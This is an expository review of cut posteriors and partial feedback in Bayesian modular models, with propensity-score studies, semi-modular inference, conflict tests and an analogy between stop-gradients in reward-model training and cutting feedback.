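McCandless and colleagues tried the full posterior and the cut on records from 303 general practices in the UK. They compared 19,274 people aged 65 or over who had started a statin with 71,050 who had not. Earlier research had established that statins reduce strokes, so the researchers knew what result a good method should produce. The statin users were much sicker at the start. For example, 55% had coronary heart disease, compared with 13% of the others. The treatment model included 40 covariates.

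| Method | Log hazard ratio (standard error) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.209 (0.039) | 1.23 |
| Two-stage, score treated as known | −0.127 (0.049) | 0.88 |
| Full posterior | −0.149 (0.051) | 0.86 |
| Cut posterior | −0.137 (0.051) | 0.87 |

Without adjustment, statins appear to raise the stroke rate by 23%. In all three adjusted analyses, they appear to lower it. The adjusted estimates differ by less than half a standard error, so feedback made no practical difference to the conclusion in this study.

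Outcome feedback changed the propensity score's coefficient for ages 75 to 84 from −0.156 in the two-stage analysis to −0.132 in the full posterior, a shift of one standard error. With the cut, the coefficient was −0.157. The proportionality restriction would produce a shift in this direction, because raising the older group's score brings its predicted stroke risk closer to its true risk. Many other coefficients, such as the one for aspirin, hardly changed.

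The estimated slope ξ was only about 0.13, so the feedback was weak. To see what stronger feedback would do, the researchers fixed ξ at values from 0 to 2 and refitted the model. As ξ increased, several coefficients moved well away from their two-stage estimates under the full posterior but stayed the same with the cut. This confirms that outcome feedback can distort the propensity score, but a slope of 2 is about 15 times larger than the estimated one.

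The cut also made the computation more efficient. Draws in a chain are correlated, so 10,000 of them contain as much information as a smaller number of independent draws. For the six reported coefficients, that number was about 240 to 300 with the full posterior and 620 to 720 with the cut. However, the researchers used the simple algorithm for the cut, which is not guaranteed to sample from the intended distribution.

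### Simulations with and without proportional effects

The same paper includes a simulation with 1,000 data sets of 100 people each, two covariates and a treatment that has no effect. In Design A, each covariate has a coefficient of 1 for the outcome and 0.5 for treatment. Design B swaps these values.

| Method | Bias, Design A | Spread, Design A | Bias, Design B | Spread, Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
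| Unadjusted | 0.686 | 0.437 | 0.693 | 0.422 |
| Full posterior | −0.006 | 0.571 | −0.016 | 0.540 |
| Cut posterior | 0.097 | 0.527 | 0.018 | 0.524 |

In Design A, the cut was more biased than the full posterior and left about a seventh of the confounding in place, but its estimates varied less between data sets. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the full posterior.

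These simulations could not show the harm the paper warns about. In both designs, the two covariates had equal effects on treatment and equal effects on the outcome. Their effects on the outcome were therefore proportional to their effects on treatment, and the score-only outcome model was correct, with a slope of 2 in Design A and 0.5 in Design B. A test of harmful feedback needs covariates whose effects on treatment and outcome are not proportional.

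Zigler's simulation has this feature. It uses 1,000 data sets of 1,000 people with six covariates. From the first covariate to the sixth, the coefficients rise from 0.1 to 0.6 for the treatment and fall from 0.6 to 0.1 for the outcome. Four of the six effects on the outcome are nonlinear, and the treatment again has no effect. The outcome model sorts people into five equal groups by propensity score. According to Kaplan, this common technique removes about 90% of the bias when there are no hidden confounders.

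| Method | Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 94.3% |
| Full posterior | 84.5% |
| Cut posterior | 98.3% |
| Full posterior, covariates added to the outcome model | 94.5% |

The full posterior gave wrong treatment coefficients and a biased treatment effect. The cut posterior recovered the coefficients but had the widest intervals of all the methods.

Zigler and five co-authors had already reported both errors in an earlier paper, *Model Feedback in Bayesian Propensity Score Estimation*. They found that the wrong coefficients distort the score's balancing property, which leads to wrong estimates of the treatment effect. They also showed that the score and the effect can be estimated jointly if the outcome model includes the covariates themselves as well as the score.

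A larger sample does not solve the problem. Stephens and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets at each sample size, with a continuous treatment (such as a dose), a true effect of 5 and three correlated confounders. The propensity score here is the predicted dose.

| Method | Bias, n = 200 | Bias, n = 2,000 | Coverage, n = 200 | Coverage, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | −0.355 | −0.345 | 0.1% | 0% |
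| Full posterior, covariates added | −0.092 | −0.090 | 75.0% | 2.1% |
| Cut posterior | 0.059 | 0.006 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-stage | −0.002 | 0.000 | 100% | 100% |

The full posterior's bias is about the same at both sample sizes. With more data the posterior narrows around the wrong value, so its intervals almost never contain the true effect. The cut posterior's bias falls tenfold when the sample grows tenfold. It is biased because each draw of γ gives a slightly wrong score, and adjusting for a noisy version of a confounder removes only part of the confounding. The same process probably explains the cut posterior's bias in Design A, which had only 100 people per data set.

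### Adding covariates instead of cutting

Zigler's last method corrects the full posterior without cutting feedback. The outcome model keeps the score but also includes each covariate with its own coefficient δⱼ, so a covariate's effect on the outcome is no longer tied to its effect on treatment. If the score predicts too low a risk for older patients, the outcome model can correct this through the coefficient for age, and γ can stay at the value that fits the treatment records.

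In Zigler's simulation, this worked even though the added terms were linear and most of the true effects were nonlinear. The intervals also tended to be the narrowest of the five methods. Stephens and colleagues found a less favourable result when they added the three covariates as linear terms but the true outcome also depended strongly on the product of two of them. The additions removed about three-quarters of the bias, and the rest persisted at every sample size. At n = 2,000, only 2.1% of the intervals contained the true effect.

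The repair therefore depends on how accurate the enlarged outcome model is. An analyst who uses the repair has to do some of the modelling that the propensity score was supposed to make unnecessary. The cut depends instead on the treatment model, which was correct in all the simulations described so far.

### Arguments from design and from likelihood

Donald Rubin, who introduced propensity scores with Paul Rosenbaum in 1983, argued in 2008 that researchers should estimate them without using outcome data. Researchers use propensity scores to imitate a randomised trial, whose design is complete before anyone sees an outcome. On this view, a joint fit would be wrong even if it gave accurate estimates, because it lets the results influence the design. Zigler notes that methods that cut feedback strictly follow this principle.

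In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov made a different argument, that Bayesian inference about the treatment effect does not need the propensity score if the analyst has a correct model of how treatment and covariates affect the outcome. *A Bayesian view of doubly robust causal inference* (Saarela, Belzile and Stephens, 2016) formalizes this. When the outcome model is correct and the priors are independent, the joint posterior splits into one factor for the outcome parameters and another for γ, so there is no feedback to cut and no need to adjust for the score.

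The two arguments are compatible. Together they imply that analysts need a propensity score only if they doubt their outcome model, and that in a joint fit this same model feeds back into the score. Saarela and colleagues conclude that Bayesian analysts who put the score in an outcome model must choose between a joint fit, which has a well-defined posterior but loses the balancing property, and a cut, which recovers that property but is no longer ordinary Bayesian inference.

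A cut also discards useful information about which covariates to include. A confounder affects both treatment and outcome, but treatment records alone cannot show whether a covariate affects the outcome. Adjusting for a covariate that affects only treatment can make the estimate less precise without removing any bias. Zigler and Francesca Dominici therefore used the joint model with added covariates and averaged over different sets of them, so that the outcomes could help determine which ones mattered.

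### Why a cut can overstate uncertainty

In the offset and cancer examples, treating the upstream estimate as known made the downstream interval far too narrow, and the cut corrected this. With propensity scores, the cut's intervals can be too wide because, unlike in those examples, the same people supply both the treatment and outcome data.

Suppose that, by chance, more of the severely ill patients received the drug than their true scores would predict. Unlike the true score, an estimated score reflects what happened in the sample, so it adjusts for some of this imbalance. Saarela and colleagues prove that, for a common type of outcome model, using an estimated score gives an estimate of the treatment effect that is at least as precise in large samples as using the true score. The gain can be large. In the simulation by Stephens and colleagues, at n = 200, the typical error was 0.417 with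 the true score and 0.071 with an estimated one.

The cut draws many values of γ around the best estimate, and each draw undoes some of this adjustment. The estimated treatment effect varies between draws, and the cut adds this variation to its uncertainty. Saarela and colleagues tested this in 5,000 simulated data sets with a wrong outcome model and a correct treatment model. The cut had almost no bias, but its average standard error was 1.6 times the actual spread of its estimates, and 99.9% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect. The full posterior had a standard error of the right size but a bias of 4.8%, and 89.1% of its intervals contained the true effect.

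An interval that is too wide is safer than a narrow one that excludes the true value, but it could lead a study to miss a real benefit or harm. Making an interval 1.6 times too wide loses about as much precision as throwing away 60% of the sample.

Stephens and colleagues recommend a method based on the Bayesian bootstrap. It gives each person a random weight, estimates γ from the weighted treatment data, and uses the resulting score and the same weights to estimate the treatment effect. It then repeats the process with new weights. Because both stages use the same weights, a chance imbalance in the reweighted sample affects both the score and the outcome comparison, so the adjustment still works. Coverage was 94.2% at n = 200 and 94.1% at n = 2,000, compared with 100% when the two stages used separate weights.

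The paper presents this as a two-step method and as preferable to cutting feedback. In the published discussion, Pierre Jacob and Christian Robert argued that ignoring uncertainty about γ is hard to justify from a Bayesian point of view, and that the cut's small-sample bias should soon become negligible as the sample grows. In their reply, Stephens and colleagues accepted that their preferred method could equally be called a form of cutting feedback. It carries uncertainty about γ forward, and the outcomes never influence the estimate of γ. The two sides therefore disagreed about how to carry that uncertainty into the outcome analysis, but neither wanted a misspecified outcome model to change the score.

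Saarela and colleagues avoid the dilemma by leaving the score out of the outcome model. They weight each person inversely to the probability of the treatment they received, so that the weighted sample resembles a randomised trial. One version is doubly robust, meaning it gives the right answer in large samples if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct. In the same simulation, its coverage was 94.1%, but its estimates had about a fifth more spread than those from the cut.

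### Flexible outcome models and the current state of the dispute

Richard Hahn and Andrew Herren questioned the need for a misspecified outcome model. Modern regression methods that combine many decision trees can learn complicated relationships between covariates and outcomes, and in their view Stephens and colleagues dismissed this alternative "far too hastily". They also objected that the treatment accounted for most of the variation in the outcome in the simulation. In medicine, an outcome such as blood pressure usually depends far more on other factors. A method that does not model those factors treats their influence as noise, and in Hahn and Herren's own simulations this increased its error.

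Stephens and colleagues replied that they had reached the same conclusions when they repeated one of their analyses with a treatment effect of 0, and again with an effect of 1 and more random noise. This only partly answers the objection, because neither change increased the part of the outcome that depends on covariates, which is the part a flexible model could explain.

Their other replies are more persuasive. When many people receive a treatment but few have the outcome, the data provide more information for modelling treatment than for modelling the outcome. The statin study, for example, had 19,274 treated patients but only 3,713 strokes. Outcome regression can also fail when patients receive treatments in sequence. Suppose the first treatment improves a patient's health, and doctors use that improvement to decide on the second. An analyst has to adjust for health to estimate the effect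 of the second treatment, but doing so removes part of the first treatment's benefit from the estimate. Making the regression more flexible does not solve this, but weighting by treatment probabilities can.

Hahn and Herren also defended the cut by appealing to a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. The rule changes the probabilities of a set of alternatives while leaving all probabilities conditional on them unchanged. The cut does this with the possible values of γ, replacing their probabilities under the joint model with those from the treatment data alone and keeping the distribution of the treatment effect given each value. Because Jeffrey's rule is a recognised generalisation of Bayesian updating, the cut has a better theoretical standing than its critics allow. Whether the new probabilities are the right ones to use still depends on the analyst's reasons for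 distrusting the outcome model.

*Bayesian Propensity Score-Augmented Latent Factor Models for Causal Inference* (2026), which deals with repeated observations of the same units, estimates the propensity score independently of the outcome model. According to the paper, the treatment effect can still be biased if the outcome model uses the score incorrectly, for example by dividing people into groups at the wrong thresholds. *Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects Using Proxies of a Latent Interference Network* (2025), which studies treatments whose effects spread between connected people, also removes feedback from the outcome model.

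*A Bayesian factor analysis model for non-randomised staggered designs* (2025) argues for a joint fit in a different setting, where places adopt a policy at different times. The shared quantities are unobserved factors that influence both the outcomes and the timing of adoption, so the timing contains information about them. Ignoring the model of the timing gives a cut posterior, in which treatment data cannot inform the factors, and may make the estimates less precise. *Bayesian Doubly Robust Causal Inference via Posterior Coupling* (2025) still describes joint modelling and cutting feedback as "two conflicting approaches", and proposes a third way of combining the two models.

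## Choosing between full, partial and no feedback

A propensity score analyst often knows that the outcome model is wrong. In most modular analyses, the analyst only suspects that the downstream module is wrong, and has to weigh the bias that feedback may add against the information that a cut would discard. The better choice depends on how wrong the module is, which the analyst usually does not know.

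### The break-even point in the offset example

Return to the offset example, with its 100 reliable observations z, 1,000 biased observations w and prior standard deviation of 0.1 for the offset. Suppose that φ is still 0 but the true offset is b instead of 1. The two estimates of φ are:

Full posterior mean: 0.524 × (mean of z) + 0.476 × (mean of w)

Cut posterior mean: mean of z

The cut mean is unbiased and has a variance of 0.01, so its expected squared error over repeated samples is 0.01 for every b. The full mean has a bias of 0.476b and a smaller variance, 0.524² × 0.01 + 0.476² × 0.001 ≈ 0.0030. Its expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

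0.0030 + 0.227b²

The full posterior's error equals the cut's, 0.01, when the offset b is about 0.18 (b² ≈ 0.031). It is less than a third of the cut's error when there is no offset and 23 times the cut's error when the offset is 1.

The break-even offset is about 1.8 prior standard deviations from zero. If the prior described the offset accurately, a larger one would occur only 8% of the time, so an analyst who trusts the prior has little reason to cut. An analyst who needs reliable intervals should cut at smaller offsets, because at the break-even point the full posterior's 95% intervals contain the true φ only about 86% of the time.

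### Semi-modular inference

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, proposed a compromise that lets the downstream data count at reduced weight, much as a programmer can scale down a gradient instead of blocking it. The analyst chooses a power λ between 0 and 1 and works in two stages:

Stage 1: p(φ, η′ | z, w) ∝ p(φ) p(z|φ) × p(η′|φ) p(w|φ, η′)^λ

Stage 2: p(η | φ, w), as in the full and cut posteriors

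The first stage estimates φ and a temporary copy of the downstream parameter, η′, which the analyst then discards. The second stage estimates η again for each value of φ, using the downstream data at full weight. Raising the downstream likelihood to a power of 1 in the first stage gives the full posterior, and a power of 0 gives the cut. Carmona and Nicholls built on Plummer's observation that a cut is a form of multiple imputation, reasoning that better imputed values of φ should improve the second stage.

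In the offset example, the power λ changes the variance of the sampling error in w from 0.001 to 0.001/λ but doesn't change the prior on the offset, so the feedback term has a variance of 0.01 + 0.001/λ. The table gives the resulting estimate of φ when the sample means are 0 and 1. It also gives the expected squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for different true offsets.

| Power λ | Estimate of φ | Error, offset 0 | Error, offset 0.2 | Error, offset 1 |
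|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | 0.476 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 229.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 115.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 15.4 |
| 0 (cut) | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the true offset is 0.2, both intermediate powers give lower error than the full posterior and the cut posterior. The best power is about 0.03, with an error of 8.0.

Raising the likelihood of the 1,000 biased observations to the power 0.1 makes them count as 100, but the estimate of φ still moves a third of the way to their mean, because the overconfident prior causes most of the error.

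A later version applies the power to the whole feedback term p(w|φ), which also weakens the influence of the prior. In that version, a power of 0.1 puts φ at 0.083, the same as a power of 0.01 in the original. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* found that the two versions behaved very similarly in a different example, so how much they differ depends on the model. The original is easier to compute because using the temporary copy η′ avoids calculating the integral in p(w|φ).

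### Predicting upstream and downstream data

Jacob and colleagues suggest comparing distributions by how well they predict data. Their score sums the log probabilities that a distribution assigns to each observation given the earlier ones. Higher scores are better, and only differences between scores for the same data matter. Jacob and colleagues applied the score to the offset example, Plummer's cancer data and data simulated from Zigler's propensity score design.

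| Example | Upstream data, no feedback | Upstream data, full | Downstream data, cut | Downstream data, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | −144.5 | −165.0 | −1,443.4 | −1,423.2 |
| Cancer | −64.8 | −74.9 | 11,176.0 | 11,285.1 |
| Propensity score | −632.9 | −664.4 | −648.7 | −646.2 |

Compared with the cut, feedback worsened predictions of the upstream data and improved predictions of the downstream data in every example. The worked offset example helps explain why. Predictions of w depend only on the sum of φ and the offset. The true sum is 1, and the estimated sum averages 0.95 under the full posterior and 0.91 under the cut, even though the full posterior is badly wrong about both φ and the offset.

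An analyst who only wants to forecast w should therefore not cut. But many analysts want φ to keep the meaning it has in the upstream module, such as an infection rate or a probability of treatment. Jacob and colleagues point out that a misspecified downstream module can turn φ into whatever value makes that module fit. They propose that these analysts first choose the distribution of φ that best predicts the upstream data, then use downstream predictions to choose among the joint distributions with that marginal. This procedure selected the cut in all three examples.

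### Tests for conflict between modules

Yu and colleagues test whether the full and cut posteriors differ by more than they would if the model were correct. They measure the KL divergence between the two, which depends only on their distributions for φ. They then simulate many downstream data sets from the model, given the real upstream data, and calculate the divergence for each. If the divergence for the real data exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, the modules conflict. Each simulated data set needs a new fit, so they use fast variational approximations.

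For the cancer data, the real divergence was larger than in all 100 simulations. When Yu and colleagues replaced the cancer counts with counts simulated from the straight-line model, the check correctly detected no conflict.

The offset example shows how sensitive the check is. Given z, the model predicts that the two sample means will differ by about zero, with a variance of 0.021. Uncertainty about φ and about the offset each contribute 0.01, and sampling error in w adds 0.001. The standard deviation is therefore 0.145, so an observed difference of 1 clearly conflicts with this prediction, at 6.9 standard deviations from zero.

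A test at the usual 5% level would detect a conflict only if the sample means differed by more than 0.28. If the true offset is 0.28, the test misses it about half the time, even though the full posterior's expected squared error is then twice the cut posterior's. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that feedback is safe. A failed test doesn't show which module is faulty, because the same difference would appear if w were accurate and z were biased, so the analyst needs separate reasons for trusting z to justify protecting φ from w.

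### Posterior risk when the error is hard to detect

When a test cannot show whether the cut or the full posterior is more accurate, a weighted mixture of the two may do better than either. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) analyses such mixtures under two main assumptions, that the upstream module is correct and that the downstream module's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Real errors do not shrink like this, but a fixed error would become obvious in a large sample, and the cut posterior would then be the more accurate one. A shrinking error keeps the bias comparable in size to the standard error, so standard tests cannot reliably show which posterior is more accurate.

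Under these assumptions, Frazier and Nott prove that the cut posterior mean for φ has no bias in large samples. The full posterior mean has the smallest possible variance but a bias of unknown size.

Their method draws φ from the full posterior with probability ω and from the cut posterior otherwise. In one version for a single parameter, the weight is

ω = (cut variance − full variance) / (cut mean − full mean)², up to a maximum of 1

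The numerator is the apparent gain in precision from feedback, and the denominator grows with the disagreement between the two posteriors. When the sample means in the offset example are 0 and 1, ω is 0.0048/0.227 ≈ 0.02, so the method almost cuts feedback. If the means differed by only 0.2, ω would be about a half, and if they differed by less than 0.145, it would be 1.

Posterior risk is the loss averaged over both the posterior and repeated data sets. Frazier and Nott prove that, under certain conditions, the mixture's posterior risk is never higher than the cut's, however large the bias, as long as it is finite. The cut's point estimates are inadmissible, meaning that another estimate does at least as well in every case and better in some. The mixture beats the full posterior only when the bias is large enough.

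The main condition requires feedback to improve precision in several directions at once. For one choice of loss, it reduces to having more than two parameters. This resembles the James–Stein result, in which shrinking three or more estimates together reduces their total error. The offset example has only one shared parameter and does not meet the general condition, though the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. In a simulation with two parameters in total, the mixture did slightly worse than the cut when the downstream data were heavily contaminated.

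Frazier and Nott also tried the method on 500 simulated data sets, each with 100 groups of measurements. They estimated the spread of measurements within one group. The upstream module used only the scatter around each group's average, while the downstream module assumed that the groups' true means followed a normal distribution. The target group broke this assumption because its mean was an outlier. They made the outlier less extreme as the number of measurements grew. The table gives the posterior risk, multiplied by 100.

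| Measurements per group | Outlying mean | Full | Cut | Mixture | Average ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.69 | 3.58 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The mixture was as accurate as the cut when the outlier was extreme and more accurate than both alternatives otherwise. However, only the cut's intervals for φ are guaranteed to have the right coverage in large samples, and any positive ω removes that guarantee.

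The right amount of feedback also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In a model of ancient farming in Mesopotamia, Frazier and Nott obtained a full cut when they targeted the effect of a settlement's size on how heavily its fields were manured. When they targeted the effects of five individual sites, ω ranged from 0.2 to 1.

### Learning the power from held-out data

The power in semi-modular inference has no such formula. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* estimates it by holding back part of the trusted module's data. The researchers fit the model with many powers and score how well each predicts the held-out data. They combine the scores with a prior to get a posterior for the power. They then refit the model to all the data, usually with a single estimate of the power.

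The analyst can choose the power either to predict new observations one at a time or to centre the posterior near the best value of the parameter, and these aims can favour different powers. As the held-out data grow, the posterior for the power normally narrows to a point when the aim is prediction, but stays spread out when the aim is to centre the parameter's posterior.

The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated data sets in which noisy readings tracked an unseen quantity over time. They knew its true value at some times and had to estimate it at others. The model assumed equal noise at both sets of times. The learned power gave better predictions than either the full posterior or the cut when this assumption was false, but the full posterior was best when it was true.

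They fitted the model to 10 blocks of data and held out 50 to choose the power. Few real studies could hold out so much. Partial feedback is most attractive when upstream data are scarce, which is also when holding some out harms the fit most. In their examples, though, the results didn't depend much on how they split the data.

All these methods need a measure of upstream accuracy that doesn't come from the doubtful module. Jacob and colleagues use predictions of the upstream data, and the learning-rate method uses held-out data from the same source. Yu and colleagues take the upstream posterior as the baseline for their test, while Frazier and Nott assume that the upstream module is correct. An analyst who judged by downstream fit alone would have chosen the full posterior over the cut in all three of Jacob and colleagues' examples, including the two simulations where the true parameters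 showed that this choice was wrong.

### Several doubtful modules

There are 2^d ways to choose which of d doubtful modules to cut, or 32,768 for 15 modules. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a separate influence parameter between 0 and 1 for each module. A copula describes how several variables depend on one another, separately from each variable's own distribution, called its marginal. The researchers trust the copula and doubt the marginals. When a marginal's influence is 0, only the ranks of that variable's values inform the copula, so a wrong marginal cannot distort it. A search algorithm looks for the influence values that maximise a performance measure chosen by the analyst.

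Knowing which module is wrong is not enough to decide which one to cut. In 100 simulated data sets with two variables, the first marginal was correct and the second was wrong. Cutting only the second improved the estimates of the dependence and of the second marginal, but made the estimate of the first marginal worse. The full posterior had underestimated the dependence between the variables, which limited how much the wrong marginal could affect the correct one. With the dependence estimated better, the wrong marginal affected the correct one more.

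More data does not correct a poor choice of influence values. The paper proves that these values determine where the posterior concentrates in large samples, whereas the weight on the likelihood in an ordinary single-module analysis normally affects only the posterior's width.

The researchers applied the method to stock market volatility and the yields on AAA and riskier BBB US corporate bonds. The search gave the volatility marginal an influence of 1.00, the AAA marginal 0.61 and the BBB marginal 0.00. It chose these values by how well the marginals fitted the data, although the study aimed to estimate dependence. The researchers assessed dependence separately by comparing the posteriors with the raw data, which showed an asymmetric relationship between volatility and yields. The cut and partial-feedback posteriors reproduced this asymmetry, but the full posterior made the relationship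 almost perfectly symmetric.

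## The stop-gradient as a counterpart of the cut

A stop-gradient keeps a downstream loss from changing upstream weights, much as a cut keeps downstream data from changing upstream parameters. Carmona and Nicholls (2022) used a stop-gradient to compute cut posteriors in *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors*. Their paper is about statistical models and does not address reward. Extending the comparison to a network that learns from reward takes further algebra, and the match is close but incomplete.

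### The joint update and the blocked update

In a network with two parts, an encoder with weights φ computes shared features, and a head with weights η turns them into an output. The upstream loss U(φ) measures the error of the features on their original task, such as predicting text. The downstream loss D(φ, η) measures the head's error in predicting a reward or a preference. It depends on both sets of weights because the head takes the encoder's features as input.

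With a step size of ε, joint training repeats two updates:

φ ← φ − ε (∂U/∂φ + ∂D/∂φ)

η ← η − ε ∂D/∂η

A stop-gradient between the encoder and the head removes one term:

φ ← φ − ε ∂U/∂φ

η ← η − ε ∂D/∂η

The head still receives the current features. To compare this with the two-module model, let each loss be a negative log probability:

U(φ) = −log p(φ) − log p(z|φ)

D(φ, η) = −log p(η|φ) − log p(w|φ, η)

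U + D is then the negative log of the full posterior, up to a constant, so joint training is a search for the posterior's maximum.

| Network | Two-module model |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights φ | Upstream parameters φ |
| Head weights η | Downstream parameters η |
| Text or other upstream training data | Upstream data z |
| Rewards or preference labels | Downstream data w |
| ∂U/∂φ | What z and the prior imply about φ |
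| ∂D/∂φ | Feedback from w to φ |
| ∂D/∂η | Estimation of η given φ |
| Stop-gradient | Leaving out p(w\|φ) |

Preference data fit this scheme well. A reward model's usual training loss is minus the log probability of people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, so it corresponds to a likelihood. Squared error also corresponds to a likelihood, one with normally distributed noise. Other losses fit generalised Bayesian inference. Frazier and Nott give each module's loss its own learning rate, which sets how much the loss counts against the prior. The weights a programmer puts on a network's losses serve the same purpose.

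The match is looser for the feedback itself. The Bayesian feedback term p(w|φ) averages over every value of η, and the gradient of its logarithm is minus the average of ∂D/∂φ over the posterior for η given φ and w. A network uses ∂D/∂φ at a single value of η, usually a random one at the start of training. The reward signal can therefore move the features to suit an untrained head, which has no parallel in the full posterior.

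*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes this hazard, noting that a randomly initialised reward head can distort a language model's pretrained features. The paper proposes keeping the original text-generating head and training it alongside the reward head on the same features. In the terms used here, this is a joint fit with a live upstream loss, in which the reward gradient still reaches the features but the text loss counteracts it.

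### A worked example with one shared feature

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero and variance one. The encoder computes a single feature, h = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂. The upstream task is to make h equal x₁. The reward signal is x₁ + x₂, and the head predicts it as ηh. For example, x₁ could be the accuracy of an answer and x₂ its length, with raters who like both.

Because the inputs are independent, the expected squared errors are simple:

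U = (φ₁ − 1)² + φ₂²

D = (ηφ₁ − 1)² + (ηφ₂ − 1)²

With a stop-gradient, the encoder minimises U alone, which gives φ = (1, 0) and an upstream error of 0. The feature is then x₁, so D = (η − 1)² + 1. The best head has η = 1 and an error of 1, because it cannot predict the part of the reward that comes from x₂.

Joint training minimises U + D. For any fixed η, the best encoder weights are

φ₁ = (1 + η)/(1 + η²), φ₂ = η/(1 + η²)

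Substituting these gives a total error of (η² − 2η + 2)/(η² + 1), which is smallest when η² = η + 1, at the golden ratio, η ≈ 1.62. The table also shows two compromises that multiply ∂D/∂φ by a factor λ between 0 and 1.

| Training | φ | η | Upstream error | Downstream error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (λ = 1) | (0.72, 0.45) | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Scaled gradient, λ = 0.5 | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.41 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
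| Scaled gradient, λ = 0.1 | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Stop-gradient (λ = 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Joint training reduces the total error from 1 to 0.38 by mixing x₂ into the feature, which makes the feature lose information about x₁. Even a new linear reader fitted to recover x₁ from h would have an error of 0.28.

Whether this is harmful depends on what x₂ represents. If x₂ is length and reflects a bias of the raters, the blocked network has lost nothing of value, and the joint network has contaminated its measure of accuracy. If x₂ is a real quality that was left out of the upstream task, the blocked network has discarded useful evidence. The errors in the table are the same in both cases, so a developer needs some other reason to distrust the reward, just as an analyst needs a reason to distrust the downstream module.

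In this example, a little feedback (small λ) raises the upstream error to only about λ² and lowers the downstream error to about 1 − 2λ. The same pattern holds for smooth losses in general, because the encoder starts at the minimum of U, where the slope is zero, so a small move away from it barely raises U. This favours partial feedback over a complete block, provided that U measures everything the other tasks need from the features.

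The conflict also depends on the encoder having only one feature. With two features, a jointly trained encoder could store x₁ in one and x₂ in the other, bringing both errors to zero.

### Two-stage estimates and lost uncertainty

Training with a stop-gradient settles when neither update changes the weights. For the encoder, this requires ∂U/∂φ = 0, which does not depend on η or the reward. If training has reached a minimum, the resulting φ̂ minimises U. For the head, it requires ∂D/∂η = 0 with the encoder at φ̂, so η̂ minimises D(φ̂, η). An analyst would get the same answer by estimating φ first and then treating the estimate as known. Training both parts at once changes only the path η takes to η̂. In a large network the minima may be local, but the same argument applies to each.

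Pompe and colleagues define the two-step estimator by the same pair of optimisations. They also prove that, under standard conditions, the cut posterior concentrates around this estimator as the data grow. The stop-gradient and the cut posterior therefore agree about the centre in large samples, but only the cut posterior has a width. When φ and η are single numbers, their formula for the cut posterior's variance amounts to

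variance of η ≈ variance of η if φ were known + (change in the best η per unit of φ)² × variance of φ

A network trained with a stop-gradient passes on a single φ̂, so it omits the second part, as the point estimate did in the offset example.

In the two-input example, suppose the upstream target is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the developer has 100 upstream examples and 10,000 rewards. Each encoder weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Near φ = (1, 0), the best η falls by one unit for each unit of φ₁ and rises by one for each unit of φ₂, so the encoder's uncertainty adds 0.02 to the variance of η. If φ were known, the variance of η would be only 0.0001. Counting only the head's uncertainty therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.01, when the correct figure is about 0.14. More rewards would not help, because they reduce only the variance that comes from the head.

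Carmona and Nicholls avoid this loss by applying the stop-gradient to random draws of φ. Their program fits an approximate distribution for φ instead of a single value. At each training step, it draws values of φ, uses the upstream data to improve the distribution they came from, and passes the same draws through a stop-gradient to the downstream part. The downstream part therefore learns how η should vary with φ. Carmona and Nicholls prove that this single training loop has the same solutions as fitting the two stages in sequence. An ordinary network with a stop-gradient is the special case in which the distribution of φ is concentrated at a single point.

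They also show why the block has to act on the gradient. A simpler plan would be to search for the distribution closest to the cut posterior, which already contains no feedback. The KL divergence to the cut posterior is the sum of two parts:

KL for φ + average over φ of the KL for η given φ

The second part depends on which values of φ are common. If the chosen family of distributions approximates p(η|φ, w) better for some values of φ than for others, the optimiser can lower the total by making those values more common. Downstream data would then influence φ even though the target has no feedback, and the stop-gradient prevents this.

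### Why no single loss produces the update

Suppose some loss J(φ, η) had the blocked update as its gradient. Then

∂J/∂φ = ∂U/∂φ and ∂J/∂η = ∂D/∂η

The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. Differentiating the first expression with respect to η gives zero, because U does not contain η. Differentiating the second with respect to φ gives ∂²D/∂φ∂η. If J existed, this would also have to be zero everywhere, so the features would have no effect on how the head learns. In the two-input example, the derivative of ∂D/∂η with respect to φ₂ is −2 at the blocked solution, so no such J exists.

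*Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument for a stop-gradient in an image-generating model. The idea appeared earlier in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), which studies a rule that uses a second loss's gradient only when it points in a similar direction to the main loss's gradient. The proof adds up the updates along two paths between the same two points and gets different totals, which could not happen if the updates were the gradient of a single loss.

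Cut models have a matching asymmetry. The "cut" function in the BUGS programs updates φ by a rule that ignores η, and η by a rule that depends on φ. In a joint distribution, if η depends on φ, then φ also depends on η. Frazier and Nott cite an observation by David Lunn and colleagues that the modified rules are therefore not the conditional distributions of any joint distribution. Lunn and colleagues still argued that using them can be sensible.

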